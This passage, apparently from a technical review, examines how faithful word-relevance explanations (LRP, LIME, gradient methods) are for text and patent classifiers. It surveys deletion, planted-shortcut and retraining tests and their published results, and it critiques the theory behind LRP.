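Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that used AOPC to compare explanations across different models, and they argue that such comparisons are unreliable. For example, suppose two linear models each take four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. We know each input's exact contribution, so we can rank the inputs perfectly in both models. Yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input and its output falls faster as inputs are removed.

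Redundancy lowers the highest possible comprehensiveness further. In another of their examples, each of two pairs of inputs contributes as long as at least one member is present, so no explanation can score above 0.6. Scores would be limited in the same way for a patent network that responds to any one of ten occurrences of the word "channels".

Their solution is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of the words could give for this text and this model, and to rescale:

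$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

For LRP in the three-word network, this is (6 − 1.67) / (6 − 1.67) = 1. A text of twelve words has 479 million possible orders, so the method for longer texts is beam search, which builds the orders word by word and keeps only the few best at each step. With five kept at each step, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a fast graphics processor. A thousand such texts would take about a week.

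The rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods within one model. So we need it to compare LRP on a Bi-LSTM with LRP on a convolutional network, but not to compare LRP with LIME on one patent classifier. It may take a lot of computation. Of the tasks Edin and colleagues tested, sorting news articles by topic is the closest to patent classification, and there the search had to keep 1,000 orders instead of five. They suspect this is because several words have to be removed together before the prediction changes.

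### Texts unlike anything in the training data

Removing about half the words from "an apparatus for producing a frozen confection" may leave "an for a frozen". The network has never seen text like this, so its score may fall simply because the text is broken. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this common objection to deletion tests needs a better argument. They write that, for one particular trained network, removing the words undoubtedly caused the drop.

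Their own argument is that an explanation can partly reflect chance, when readers expect it to reflect what the network learned. Suppose we train a classifier on single words, and then "remove" a word by replacing it with a placeholder that never occurred in training. Every explanation then depends on the network's output for the placeholder. Because the network learned nothing about the placeholder from the data, this output depends largely on the random values the network started with and on other technical settings.

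Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa. They removed the same random words each way and measured how much accuracy the networks lost, on the assumption that a larger loss means a stranger text:

- hiding the word from the network's attention;
- replacing it with BERT's mask token, a placeholder that BERT knows from its pretraining;
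- cutting it out, so that the text gets shorter;
- setting its vector to zero;
- averaging the predictions over words that a language model considers likely in that place.

Hiding and masking words worked best. On sentences from film reviews, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than the mask token did, and averaging over likely words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. In a real network, setting a word to zero can be one of the more disruptive ways to remove it, although it seemed the natural way in the three-word network.

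Hase and colleagues also trained the network on a second copy of each text, with the same label but most of the words missing. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average, and accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method hardly mattered. Comprehensiveness also fell, in one case by 24 points out of 100, which suggests that much of the earlier score had come from the networks' reactions to strange input. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) likewise uses masking in training, then tests individual texts by masking a share of the most important words, recalculating the importance of the rest, and repeating.

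This is a good answer for someone about to train a classifier. For a classifier already in use, it means testing a different network, so we would have to settle for removing words in several ways and checking whether the conclusion holds.

### Planting a word whose influence is known

Two methods can give opposite explanations of the same prediction. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a film-review sentence in which the word "eastwood" has the highest score according to one method and the lowest according to two others. Nobody knows which is right, because nobody knows what the network relied on. So they built networks for which they did know:

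1. They chose a shortcut, for example a made-up word that always signals a positive review.
2. They copied some of the real texts, inserted the made-up word at random positions, and gave each copy the label that the shortcut prescribes. This made the dataset 20% larger. They also built a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. They trained one network on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
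4. They checked that the first network had learned the shortcut.
5. They ran each explanation method on the first network.
6. They measured how close to the top of the ranking the planted words were.

The check in step 4 makes the test convincing. On texts whose label depends only on the shortcut, a network trained with the shortcut should almost always be right, and one trained without it should do no better than chance. The Bi-LSTMs trained with the shortcut got at least 99.8% of these texts right, and those trained on the original data got 50%. On ordinary texts, the Bi-LSTMs trained with the shortcut lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on average, so they could still do the original task.

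They also used two other kinds of shortcut. In one, the made-up word counts only if another particular word is also in the text. In the other, the order of two made-up words determines the label. These resemble shortcuts that networks have learned by themselves, such as relying on "3 out of 10" in a film review and largely ignoring the rest.

There are two measures of the ranking. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ planted words that appear in its top $k$. The rank is how far down the ranking we have to go to find all of them. If the method puts one of two planted words first and the other seventh, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 7.

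Planting words removes nothing from a text, so this test avoids the problem of broken texts. However, planted words may not be like natural ones. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, consider this the most valid of the earlier approaches but point out that a network may behave very differently on texts with and without a planted shortcut. Bastings and colleagues partly reduce this difference by also scattering single shortcut words through ordinary texts, where they don't indicate the class. Still, a planted word decides the class by itself, while a patent network may add up weak evidence from forty technical terms. A method that finds the planted word every time could misrank those terms. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses a word that decides the class is unlikely to be reliable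 when the evidence is subtler.

### Masking words and training again

The last approach deals with broken texts by training a new network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it for images under the name ROAR ("remove and retrain"), and Madsen and colleagues adapted it to text. They mask the 10% of words with the highest scores in every text, including the training texts, train a new network on the result, and measure its performance. They repeat this with 20%, 30% and so on, and again with random words. If the scores are faithful, masking the top words should hurt performance more than masking random ones.

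Redundant words can hide the effect of masking. If "great" and "really liked" both reveal that a review is positive, a network may use only "great". When a faithful method identifies "great" as important and the researchers mask it, a new network trained on the masked text learns to use "really liked" instead. Its performance stays high, so the method wrongly appears unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate the scores with the new network before each further round of masking. In an artificial task with sixteen inputs, four of which carried the same information, this version of the test removed the inputs in the ideal order and the original did not. On long medical records, only the new version could show that gradient scores were faithful.

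The score is the area between the curve for random masking and the curve for the method, divided by the largest area possible. It is negative if the method does worse than random masking. Across eight datasets and two kinds of network, no explanation method was consistently the best, and the results depended on both the model and the task. Good results on film reviews are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on patents.

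Retraining doesn't test the network we wanted to explain. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, the performance comes from a series of new networks, so it mostly indicates whether a method finds the informative parts of the dataset. Suppose the original network relies on "in an amount sufficient to", but the highlights fall on "acid" and "monomer". Masking the chemical terms everywhere would make it harder for any new network to recognise Chemistry, so the unfaithful highlights would score well. The measurement itself may also be biased. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias for images, related to how blurry the explanation is.

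### What the tests would look like on patent claims

Suppose we want to test LRP on a Bi-LSTM like that of Shajalal and colleagues, with nine classes. LRP scores each occurrence of a word separately, but for patent claims it is better to treat all occurrences of a word as one unit, so that deleting "channel" removes it completely. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library with built-in deletion tests, also uses whole words by default instead of fragments, and class scores instead of probabilities.

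A Bi-LSTM has no mask token, and with FastText it has no vector for unknown words either, so we can remove a word only by cutting it out or setting its vector to zero. The two differ because the network still takes a step on a zero vector, and in that step the biases and the previous output update the gates and the memory. We should test both. Akter et al. warn that deletion results depend on the replacement value, the regions removed and the order of removal, so a result that holds for only one kind of removal would be weak.

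A sample of 1,000 test patents would match what Edin and colleagues used for most datasets. It should cover all nine classes and include patents that the network got wrong, because examiners need the highlights most for those. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary between tasks and kinds of input. LRP could be faithful enough for Electricity but not for "General", where the network missed more than half of the patents, and a single average would hide this difference.

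In a claim of 300 words, the steps that DeYoung and colleagues use would remove 3, 15, 30, 60 and 150 words. All methods must remove the same number, since *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that these tests can unfairly penalise methods that lose different amounts of information. The usual control removes random words, but this is too easy to beat in patents because many of those words will be "the", "said" or "wherein". A better control would remove random technical nouns that occur as often as the highlighted ones. If LRP can't beat this control, its highlights show only that the network uses technical vocabulary.

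LIME is a natural method to compare against because researchers have already applied it to patents. It has an advantage in deletion tests, though, because it also computes its scores by removing words. Edin and colleagues cite the general criticism that such tests may measure only how similar a method is to the test. LIME's disadvantage is the length of patent claims. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argue that as texts get longer, only a tiny share of the copies with randomly removed words still resemble the original prediction, which leaves little useful data for fitting LIME's linear model. With 1,000 copies of a 300-word claim, LIME would have to estimate 300 weights from 1,000 results.

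Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 passes through the network and added a stronger baseline, random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that scores best on the measure. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine out of ten comparisons. A test on patent classifiers should include it, to show how far LRP is from the best result a simple search can find.

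For the planted-word test, we would copy some of the claims, insert an invented word in each and assign one of the nine classes according to the word. The network trained on the original claims should then score about 11% on the planted test set, which is chance, and the network trained on the planted claims should score close to 100%. Inserting the word three times in some claims would also show whether LRP marks every occurrence or only one. A more realistic variant would plant a drafting phrase such as "in an amount sufficient to", after removing the phrase from all other claims. This comes closest to testing whether LRP would expose a network that had learned a law firm's habits, which is what a developer needs to know.

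Retraining takes the most computation of any test. With ten levels of masking and five networks per level, as in the study by Madsen and colleagues, testing one explanation method requires training 50 networks and explaining every training text again for each one. The larger of Shajalal and colleagues' datasets has 1.2 million training claims, so the test would require 60 million LRP explanations, while LIME with 1,000 copies per claim would require 60 billion runs of the network. The smaller dataset, with 25,000 training patents, would require 1.25 million explanations, which is manageable for LRP but still means over a billion runs for LIME.

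## How has relevance propagation done in tests on text classifiers?

Shajalal and colleagues explained convolutional and recurrent patent classifiers. In tests on other text classifiers of these kinds, LRP has usually ranked first or close to it. But much of the evidence comes from Arras and colleagues, a group that includes several of LRP's inventors. Their early studies compared LRP only with a weak alternative, and the tests date from 2016 to 2019.

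### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

Arras and colleagues ran the first of these tests in 2016 on their convolutional newsgroup classifier, which assigned 80.19% of test posts to the right one of twenty topics. They took the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each by setting the word vectors to zero. They compared LRP only with random deletion and sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by the squared length of its gradient. This score reflects how steeply the class score changes with the word's vector, but not in which direction.

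For posts that the network classified correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first, and accuracy fell fastest when LRP ranked the words. For misclassified posts, they computed relevance for the correct topic and deleted the lowest-scoring words first. Accuracy rose most with LRP, so the words it scored negatively had kept the network from the right answer. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion in this second test. Its scores are never negative, so its lowest-ranked words are those with no influence.

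The paper reports these results as curves, which show the order of the methods but not the exact size of LRP's lead. A more serious limitation is that the test compares LRP with unsigned slopes. Gradient × input also gives signed scores, and in a ReLU network like this one it differs from LRP only through the biases and the stabilising constant. The test therefore mostly shows that signed contributions beat unsigned slopes, and it provides little evidence on whether passing relevance back layer by layer adds anything.

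A longer study of the same task by Arras and colleagues adds a third deletion test. For misclassified posts, they computed each word's relevance to the topic the network had wrongly chosen and deleted the words that supported it most. Accuracy again rose fastest with LRP. This test is the closest of the three to a patent examiner's situation, because an examiner sees only the class the network chose and doesn't know whether it is right.

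### Equal accuracy, different words

The longer study also includes a linear support vector machine (SVM) that only weighs how often each word occurs. It classified 80.10% of the posts correctly, almost the same share as the convolutional network. Its LRP score for each word is that word's contribution plus an equal share of the bias.

The network and the SVM produced very different lists of most relevant words. For the space topic, the network's list began with "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA", while the SVM's top twenty included the personal names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". The word "henry" occurred 201 times in the training posts, 79.1% of them in the space group. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is better suited to identifying relevant words.

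That conclusion confuses the classifier with the explanation. The SVM added points for "henry", so the mark on the name is faithful, and it shows a developer that the SVM has learned who posts in which group. In patents, a mark on a law firm's stock phrase would be a similar case. The comparison is useful because it shows that the SVM relied on worse evidence than the network, but the SVM's explanations are, if anything, more trustworthy than the network's.

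To quantify the difference, the researchers introduced an "explanatory power index". For each post, they added up the word vectors, weighted by relevance, and checked how well the topics of the most similar posts predicted the post's own topic. The network scored 0.808 and the SVM 0.798, suspiciously close to their classification accuracies of 0.802 and 0.801. The weights come from the relevance for the predicted topic, so they already contain information about the prediction, and the index may measure little more than the classifiers' accuracy.

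### Film reviews and a Bi-LSTM

Arras and colleagues tested the Bi-LSTM on single sentences from film reviews, which the network sorted into five classes from very negative to very positive. It was right only 46.3% of the time, or 82.9% when it just had to tell positive from negative. They deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words. As with the newsgroups, LRP did better than both alternatives, and sensitivity analysis was worse than random at finding words that counted against a class.

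This study also found that LRP did slightly better when it left the bias's share of the relevance with the bias than when it spread that share over the inputs, as Shajalal and colleagues did for patents.

In 2019, Arras and colleagues added stronger competing methods to the comparison, namely gradient × input, occlusion and contextual decomposition. Occlusion is a leave-one-out method that sets a word's vector to zero and measures the change in the class score or probability. Contextual decomposition splits the values inside an LSTM into a part due to a chosen word and a part due to everything else.

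The researchers first tested the methods on sums, where the correct relevances are known. An LSTM with a single memory cell reads a sequence of numbers, two of which are marked by their position in the input. It learns to add these two, or to subtract the second from the first, and to ignore the rest. If the marked numbers were 0.6 and 0.8, for example, addition would give an output of 1.4, and the relevances should be 0.6 and 0.8. Subtraction would give −0.2, and the relevances should be 0.6 and −0.8. The researchers trained 50 networks for each task and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps.

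Gradient × input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and LRP with the signal-take-all rule were all nearly perfect on addition. Their results differed on subtraction, because the network has to remember which number came first. The table shows these results and those of a deletion test on the film reviews, in which the researchers removed up to three words per sentence. In the last two columns, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing words in the order given by occlusion with probabilities.

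| Method | Subtraction: correlation with first number | Subtraction: correlation with second number | Subtraction: share of relevance on the two numbers | Reviews: most relevant first | Reviews: least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | −1 | 100% | | |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal split | 0.08 | −0.29 | 42% | −3 | 3 |
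| Gradient × input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion (class score) | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% | 92 | 36 |

Only two methods passed the subtraction test, and one of them, gradient × input, did clearly worse on the reviews. Occlusion and contextual decomposition failed the subtraction test but did better on the reviews. Occlusion, like LIME, has an advantage in deletion tests. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion failed on subtraction because the network was trained only on inputs with two marked numbers and became unreliable when one was missing.

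LRP with signal-take-all did well on both, but LRP with the other gate rules failed both, so whether LRP "passed" depends on the gate rule. Even signal-take-all had only half the effect of occlusion with probabilities at finding words that counted against the correct class (last column). Occlusion with probabilities takes the scores of all the classes into account.

The single memory cell is also much simpler than a working classifier, and *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reported that LRP's results on such sums got worse with more cells.

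### Tests from outside the group

The largest independent comparison is *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, by Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) of the University of Munich. They tested LRP, with the epsilon rule and signal-take-all, on a convolutional network with max pooling and on four recurrent networks, including a Bi-LSTM.

One group of researchers deleted no words, to avoid broken sentences. They shuffled sentences from different test documents, joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents and had the network classify each one. An explanation scored a hit if its most relevant word came from a document in the predicted class. They used newsgroup posts with twenty topics and restaurant and shop reviews with two classes.

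In the second test, which was about grammar, the LSTM read only from left to right. It was given the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the most relevant word should be the subject, "link", and not "editor". The table shows how often the most relevant word was the correct one.

| Method | Reviews, LSTM | Reviews, convolutional | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional | Verbs, LSTM |
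|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Length of gradient | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE is the authors' own variant of LIME. It runs the network on thousands of short stretches of the text, each one to six words long, and fits a linear model to the class scores. It won most of the hybrid-document comparisons but did poorly on verbs, since the subject can be further from the verb than six words. LRP was the more consistent. (DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that explains the difference between the score of a text and the score of an empty one, got nearly the same results.)

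On the convolutional network, LRP and gradient × input scored the same, as expected from the mathematics. On the LSTM, LRP was 20 points ahead on newsgroups. Its advantage comes from the backward pass through the gates and disappears with the wrong gate rule. Poerner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Ancona and colleagues in which LRP, with a different treatment of the gates, did worse than gradient × input and occlusion on a sentiment LSTM.

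The results also depend on whether the explanation starts from the class score or the probability. For reviews, gradient × input on the convolutional network reached 0.95 when it started from the probability, while LRP, which started from the score, reached 0.86. With only two classes, the network can classify a review as positive by lowering the negative score, which an explanation of the positive score misses. For the twenty newsgroup topics, starting from the score did better, with 0.89 against 0.81 for the probability.

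The test checks only the most relevant word, so a method could misjudge the other 299 words of a 300-word claim and still score perfectly. LRP also did much worse on wrong predictions, where explanations are needed most. Its top word was a noun of the predicted number (singular or plural) only 52% of the time when the LSTM predicted the wrong number for the verb, compared with 91% for correct predictions. Some of these misses may not be LRP errors, because a network can rely on a word like "few", which is not a noun.

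Poerner and colleagues also used 188 newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words, and they explain why such marks are a poor standard. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the corpus, 11 of them in the electronics group. In one post, LRP marked the name as evidence for electronics, but the human annotator did not mark it. The network had probably learned to associate the name with that group, so LRP was probably right.

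Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) ran the other independent test, at Eindhoven University of Technology and the Dutch bank Rabobank, in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*. They also used a convolutional network with max pooling. They argued that deleting a word disturbs the phrases around it, so they removed features inside the network instead. In one experiment, they found the vector positions with the most total relevance and set them to zero in every word vector. The table gives the accuracy after they removed 150 positions, where lower is better.

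| Texts | Random | Gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 92.7% | 96.4% | 2.1% |
| Negative reviews | 92.4% | 98.1% | 95.7% |
| Bank reports, high-risk customers | 98.8% | 100% | 89% |
| Bank reports, low-risk customers | 100% | 95.2% | 6.0% |

LRP looks very good in two rows but no better than chance in the second row. One possible reason is that the network classifies a review as negative unless it detects positive evidence. Removing any features from a negative review would then leave the prediction unchanged. With two classes, a test like this may measure the network's default answer more than the quality of the explanation.

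In the same paper's eleven-class task, classifying customer complaints about financial products, the better method depended on how many filters the researchers removed. They started with 415 correctly classified complaints and removed the filters that each method rated most relevant. After five filters, the network still classified 239 complaints correctly with LRP's choice and 218 with the gradient's, so the gradient was ahead. After fifteen, LRP was ahead, with 7 against the gradient's 71.

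Xiong and colleagues conclude that LRP is better at finding relevant features, which is fair overall, but a feature is not a word. They calculate a position's relevance by adding up the scores of all the words at that position, while a highlight adds up the scores of all the positions in one word. LRP could get the first sum right and the second wrong. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) nevertheless gives the results of the two independent papers as its reason for including LRP.

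### The planted-word study left LRP out

The experiment closest to the developer's problem, the planted-word test by Bastings and colleagues, did not include LRP. It compared four other methods on a Bi-LSTM and on BERT. The table gives their precision on film reviews of about 200 words. In the columns headed "pair", the shortcut requires two words in the text, and a method had to find both.

| Method | Bi-LSTM, single word | Bi-LSTM, pair | BERT, single word | BERT, pair |
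|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Length of gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

All four methods found a single planted word in the Bi-LSTM, but none did well on pairs of words. Gradient × input, the method most similar to LRP, did worst. Its precision for pairs had been 0.76 on reviews of about 20 words, so longer texts seem to make it less accurate. On BERT, the length of the gradient did best, though it had come last or nearly last in most of the tests that included LRP. Each network was trained only once, so small differences mean little.

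LRP and gradient × input differ in an LSTM, so the row for gradient × input doesn't show how well LRP would do. LRP may still do poorly on the pairs. If the network learned a pair rule by letting the second word open a gate for the first, signal-take-all might give the second word no relevance, and a developer would see only half of the rule.

Tests of LRP on text have since moved to other networks. You et al. (2025) compared LRP with leave-one-out scores on transformers. Developers also keep changing the propagation rules. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) divide by the number of a unit's inputs instead of the unit's sum, which can be close to zero, and so need no $\varepsilon$. They tried this on image classifiers, so it is still only an idea for text.

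### From reviews and newsgroups to patents

These studies agree most that in a convolutional network or an LSTM of moderate size, with signal-take-all at the gates, LRP's highest-scoring words are usually among those that matter to the network's prediction. Patents differ from the test material in several ways, some of which may make LRP more reliable and others less.

The texts in these tests were much shorter than a full patent of 12,500 tokens. The film-review sentences had a few dozen words at most, and Arras and colleagues cut newsgroup posts off at 400 tokens, a range that a single claim fits within. Xiong and colleagues' bank reports come closest to a patent's length, averaging about 2,635 words, but there were only 961 of them in two classes. The percentages for the low-risk reports are consistent with a group of just 83 documents. Length is more of a concern for the Bi-LSTM than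 for the convolutional network because of the forget gates.

The tests covered between two and twenty classes, including the nine patent sections used by Shajalal and colleagues. None covered hundreds of subclasses, where a claim may plausibly fit a dozen similar ones. Poerner and colleagues' tests on reviews suggest what could go wrong. If the network separates two neighbouring subclasses mainly by lowering the score of one, an explanation of the other's score will miss the words that decided between them.

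In the newsgroup study, words without a pretrained vector were represented by zeros. A zero contributes nothing to a weighted sum, so LRP gives these words no relevance beyond a share of the bias. With the FastText vectors in the patent study, LRP can assign relevance even to a coined word that never occurred in training, but none of these tests checked whether such scores are any good. Encouragingly, some of the words that Arras and colleagues found most relevant to a topic fitted it well even though they had never occurred in the training posts.

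All the tested convolutional networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation of each filter, while the patent network averages over all positions. Averaging probably helps LRP. Suppose a filter's activations at two phrases are 4 and 3.5. Under max pooling, LRP credits the first phrase with the whole 4, but deleting it lowers the filter's output by only 0.5, because the maximum is then 3.5. Under average pooling, the output is 3.75, LRP credits the first phrase with 2, and setting its activation to zero lowers the output by exactly 2. But averaging also spreads the relevance over the whole text. With 800 two-word filters, max pooling can assign relevance to at most 1,600 words of a patent, while averaging can assign a little to all 12,500. Deleting 50 words, as in the newsgroup study, might then change almost nothing, in which case a test would have to delete a fixed share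 of the text instead.

The patent Bi-LSTM has two stacked recurrent layers, while the networks tested by Arras and colleagues and by Poerner and colleagues had one. Relevance therefore has to pass through many more gates in the patent network.

There is reasonable indirect support for the highlights from the convolutional patent network on single claims, and much less for those from the Bi-LSTM, which Shajalal and colleagues found to be the most accurate. A hybrid-document test would be easy to run on both. It needs no annotation, only sentences from patents in different sections and the fixed class labels already in the datasets.

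Much of this research no longer uses these networks. Grzeszczyk and Grzeszczyk used BERT, a transformer, in 2021, and Jiang and colleagues trained much larger transformers in 2025. Neither the epsilon rule nor signal-take-all was designed for the attention layers in transformers.

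## Does a set of scores that adds up to the prediction have to be faithful?

Besides test results, LRP's supporters offer two theoretical reasons to trust it, but neither is strong enough to replace a test. The first is that its relevances add up to the class score, and the second is that a theory called deep Taylor decomposition provides a derivation of its rules. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, quote an overview that praises LRP for "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

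### What adding up rules out

The Chemistry score in the three-word network is 5, and LRP's scores of 6 for "polymer", −2 for "paper" and 1 for "water" add up to it. The scores 5, 0 and 0 also add up to it, so a correct total doesn't show that a set of scores is faithful. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about images. A method could spread the score evenly over all the pixels, or give all of it to the first pixel, and the total would still be right. If LRP's scores are faithful, it has to be because of the rule that divides the relevance.

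Accurate scores don't have to add up to the prediction, either. The leave-one-out scores for the same text are 6, −1 and 1. Each is the exact effect of removing one word, but they sum to 6.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona and colleagues define a stricter requirement, sensitivity-n. If we remove any set of n words, the class score must drop by the sum of their scores. When a text without words has a score of zero, as here, conservation covers only the case in which we remove everything:

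| Words removed | Drop in the Chemistry score | Sum of LRP scores (6, −2, 1) | Sum of the scores (5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| polymer | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| paper | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| water | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| polymer, paper | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| polymer, water | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| paper, water | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| all three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The LRP scores are correct in five of the seven rows, while the scores 5, 0 and 0 are correct only in the last. A text of twenty words has about a million such rows, and conservation constrains only one of them.

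No three numbers could match the whole table, because the single-word rows require 6, −1 and 1, which don't add up to 5. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compare, including LRP, can match every row unless the network behaves like a linear model on the task. They found one such network, a shallow classifier of film reviews in which each word contributed almost independently of its context. All the methods gave the same scores for it, and those scores predicted the effects of removing words almost perfectly. A patent classifier that has learned to treat "milk" differently after "free of" doesn't behave like a linear model.

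### When LRP is gradient × input

Ancona and colleagues also show that the proportional rule computes a modified gradient multiplied by the input. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate a gradient, multiplies weights and slopes along every path from an input to the class score. LRP multiplies the same weights but replaces the slope at each non-linear function with the ratio of output to input, $f(z)/z$.

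For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is off. In a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, LRP with a negligible $\varepsilon$ is therefore the same as gradient × input, so one ordinary gradient calculation would give the same word scores. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion using a different method.

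LRP's −2 for "paper" is therefore a slope. It holds for small changes to the word's value, but deleting the word switches off $h_2$, so the score changes by only one point.

Gradient × input can also miss a word completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient × input gives x no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. They write that LRP avoids this problem by using large steps instead of slopes. The proportional rule doesn't avoid it, at least if the bias keeps its share, because the ReLU outputs 0 at x = 2 and so receives no relevance, and the output's bias gets the whole score.

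LRP and gradient × input differ in these cases:

- **The rule spreads the bias over the inputs.** In the earlier example of a unit with a bias of 3, "paper" had a weight of zero but received a relevance of 1. Gradient × input would give it 0. Sundararajan and colleagues require that an input with no effect on the function get a score of zero, so this version of LRP breaks one of the most basic rules for an explanation.
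- **The network uses other non-linear functions.** A sigmoid turns an input of 0.01 into about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50 while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP concentrated its relevance on a few inputs in networks with sigmoid hidden units and failed to give meaningful scores.
- **The network has gates.** Signal-take-all gives them nothing, whereas the gradient gives them a share.
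- **LRP uses the alpha-beta rule.**

Shajalal and colleagues' patent networks fall under at least the first of these, and the Bi-LSTM also has gates. Their LRP scores therefore differ from gradient × input, but the difference caused by the bias is hardly an improvement.

### Where the rules come from

Montavon and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of LRP's rules had been mainly heuristic, and proposed deep Taylor decomposition as a foundation. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by its value and slopes there. If we choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, an input for which the function is zero, we can attribute the function's value to whatever differs between the root point and the actual input:

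$$R_i = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

For an image classifier that detects buildings, a good root point might be the input photograph with the building blurred. The relevance would then fall on the building and not on the trees around it. Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and may not work, so deep Taylor decomposition finds one for each unit and passes the results backwards through the network.

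The difficulty is that a unit has many root points. The unit $h_1$ adds "polymer" and "water", which are 2 and 1, so its activation is 3. Any pair of values that adds up to zero will do as a root point:

| Root point (polymer, water) | Relevance of polymer | Relevance of water |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 3 |

Every row adds up to 3. The first row uses LRP's proportional division, and the second uses the root point closest to the actual values. We could rule out the other three rows if inputs could never be negative, but word vectors can contain negative numbers.

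Sixt and Landgraf show that the freedom to choose root points undermines the theory. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the recursive calculation reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root point, which is gradient × input when the root point is zero. But the theory was meant to give explanations more stable than the gradient. If the root points move with the input, the relevance also depends on how they move, and a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

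They also tested a requirement of the theory. The formula is exact for a ReLU network only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, so that the slopes don't change between them. They ran 1,000 random inputs through a small three-layer network with random weights, and every rule they tested placed some root points outside the region. Some root points gave the same output as the original input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. This is enough to refute a general claim, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in a trained classifier.

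The critique also weakens the case for signal-take-all. The rule's derivation from deep Taylor decomposition depends on choosing a root point at which the gate keeps its value. The rule's results on subtraction and film reviews are better evidence for it than the derivation.

Without a theory to select the rule, people need another way to choose one. Sixt and Landgraf quote the advice in an overview by LRP's developers to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". This is sensible for making explanations readable, but choosing a rule this way selects for plausibility. A developer looking for a law firm's stock phrase might well reject the one rule that reveals it because another rule's result is easier to understand.

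### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same explanations, a property they call implementation invariance. The credit for a prediction belongs to the inputs, so it should not depend on how the network computes the prediction. Training can also produce either network, depending on the random initial weights.

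We can rewrite the three-word network to see what happens. Add a bias of 3 to $h_1$, so that its activation rises from 3 to 6, and subtract 6 from the Chemistry score to make up for it:

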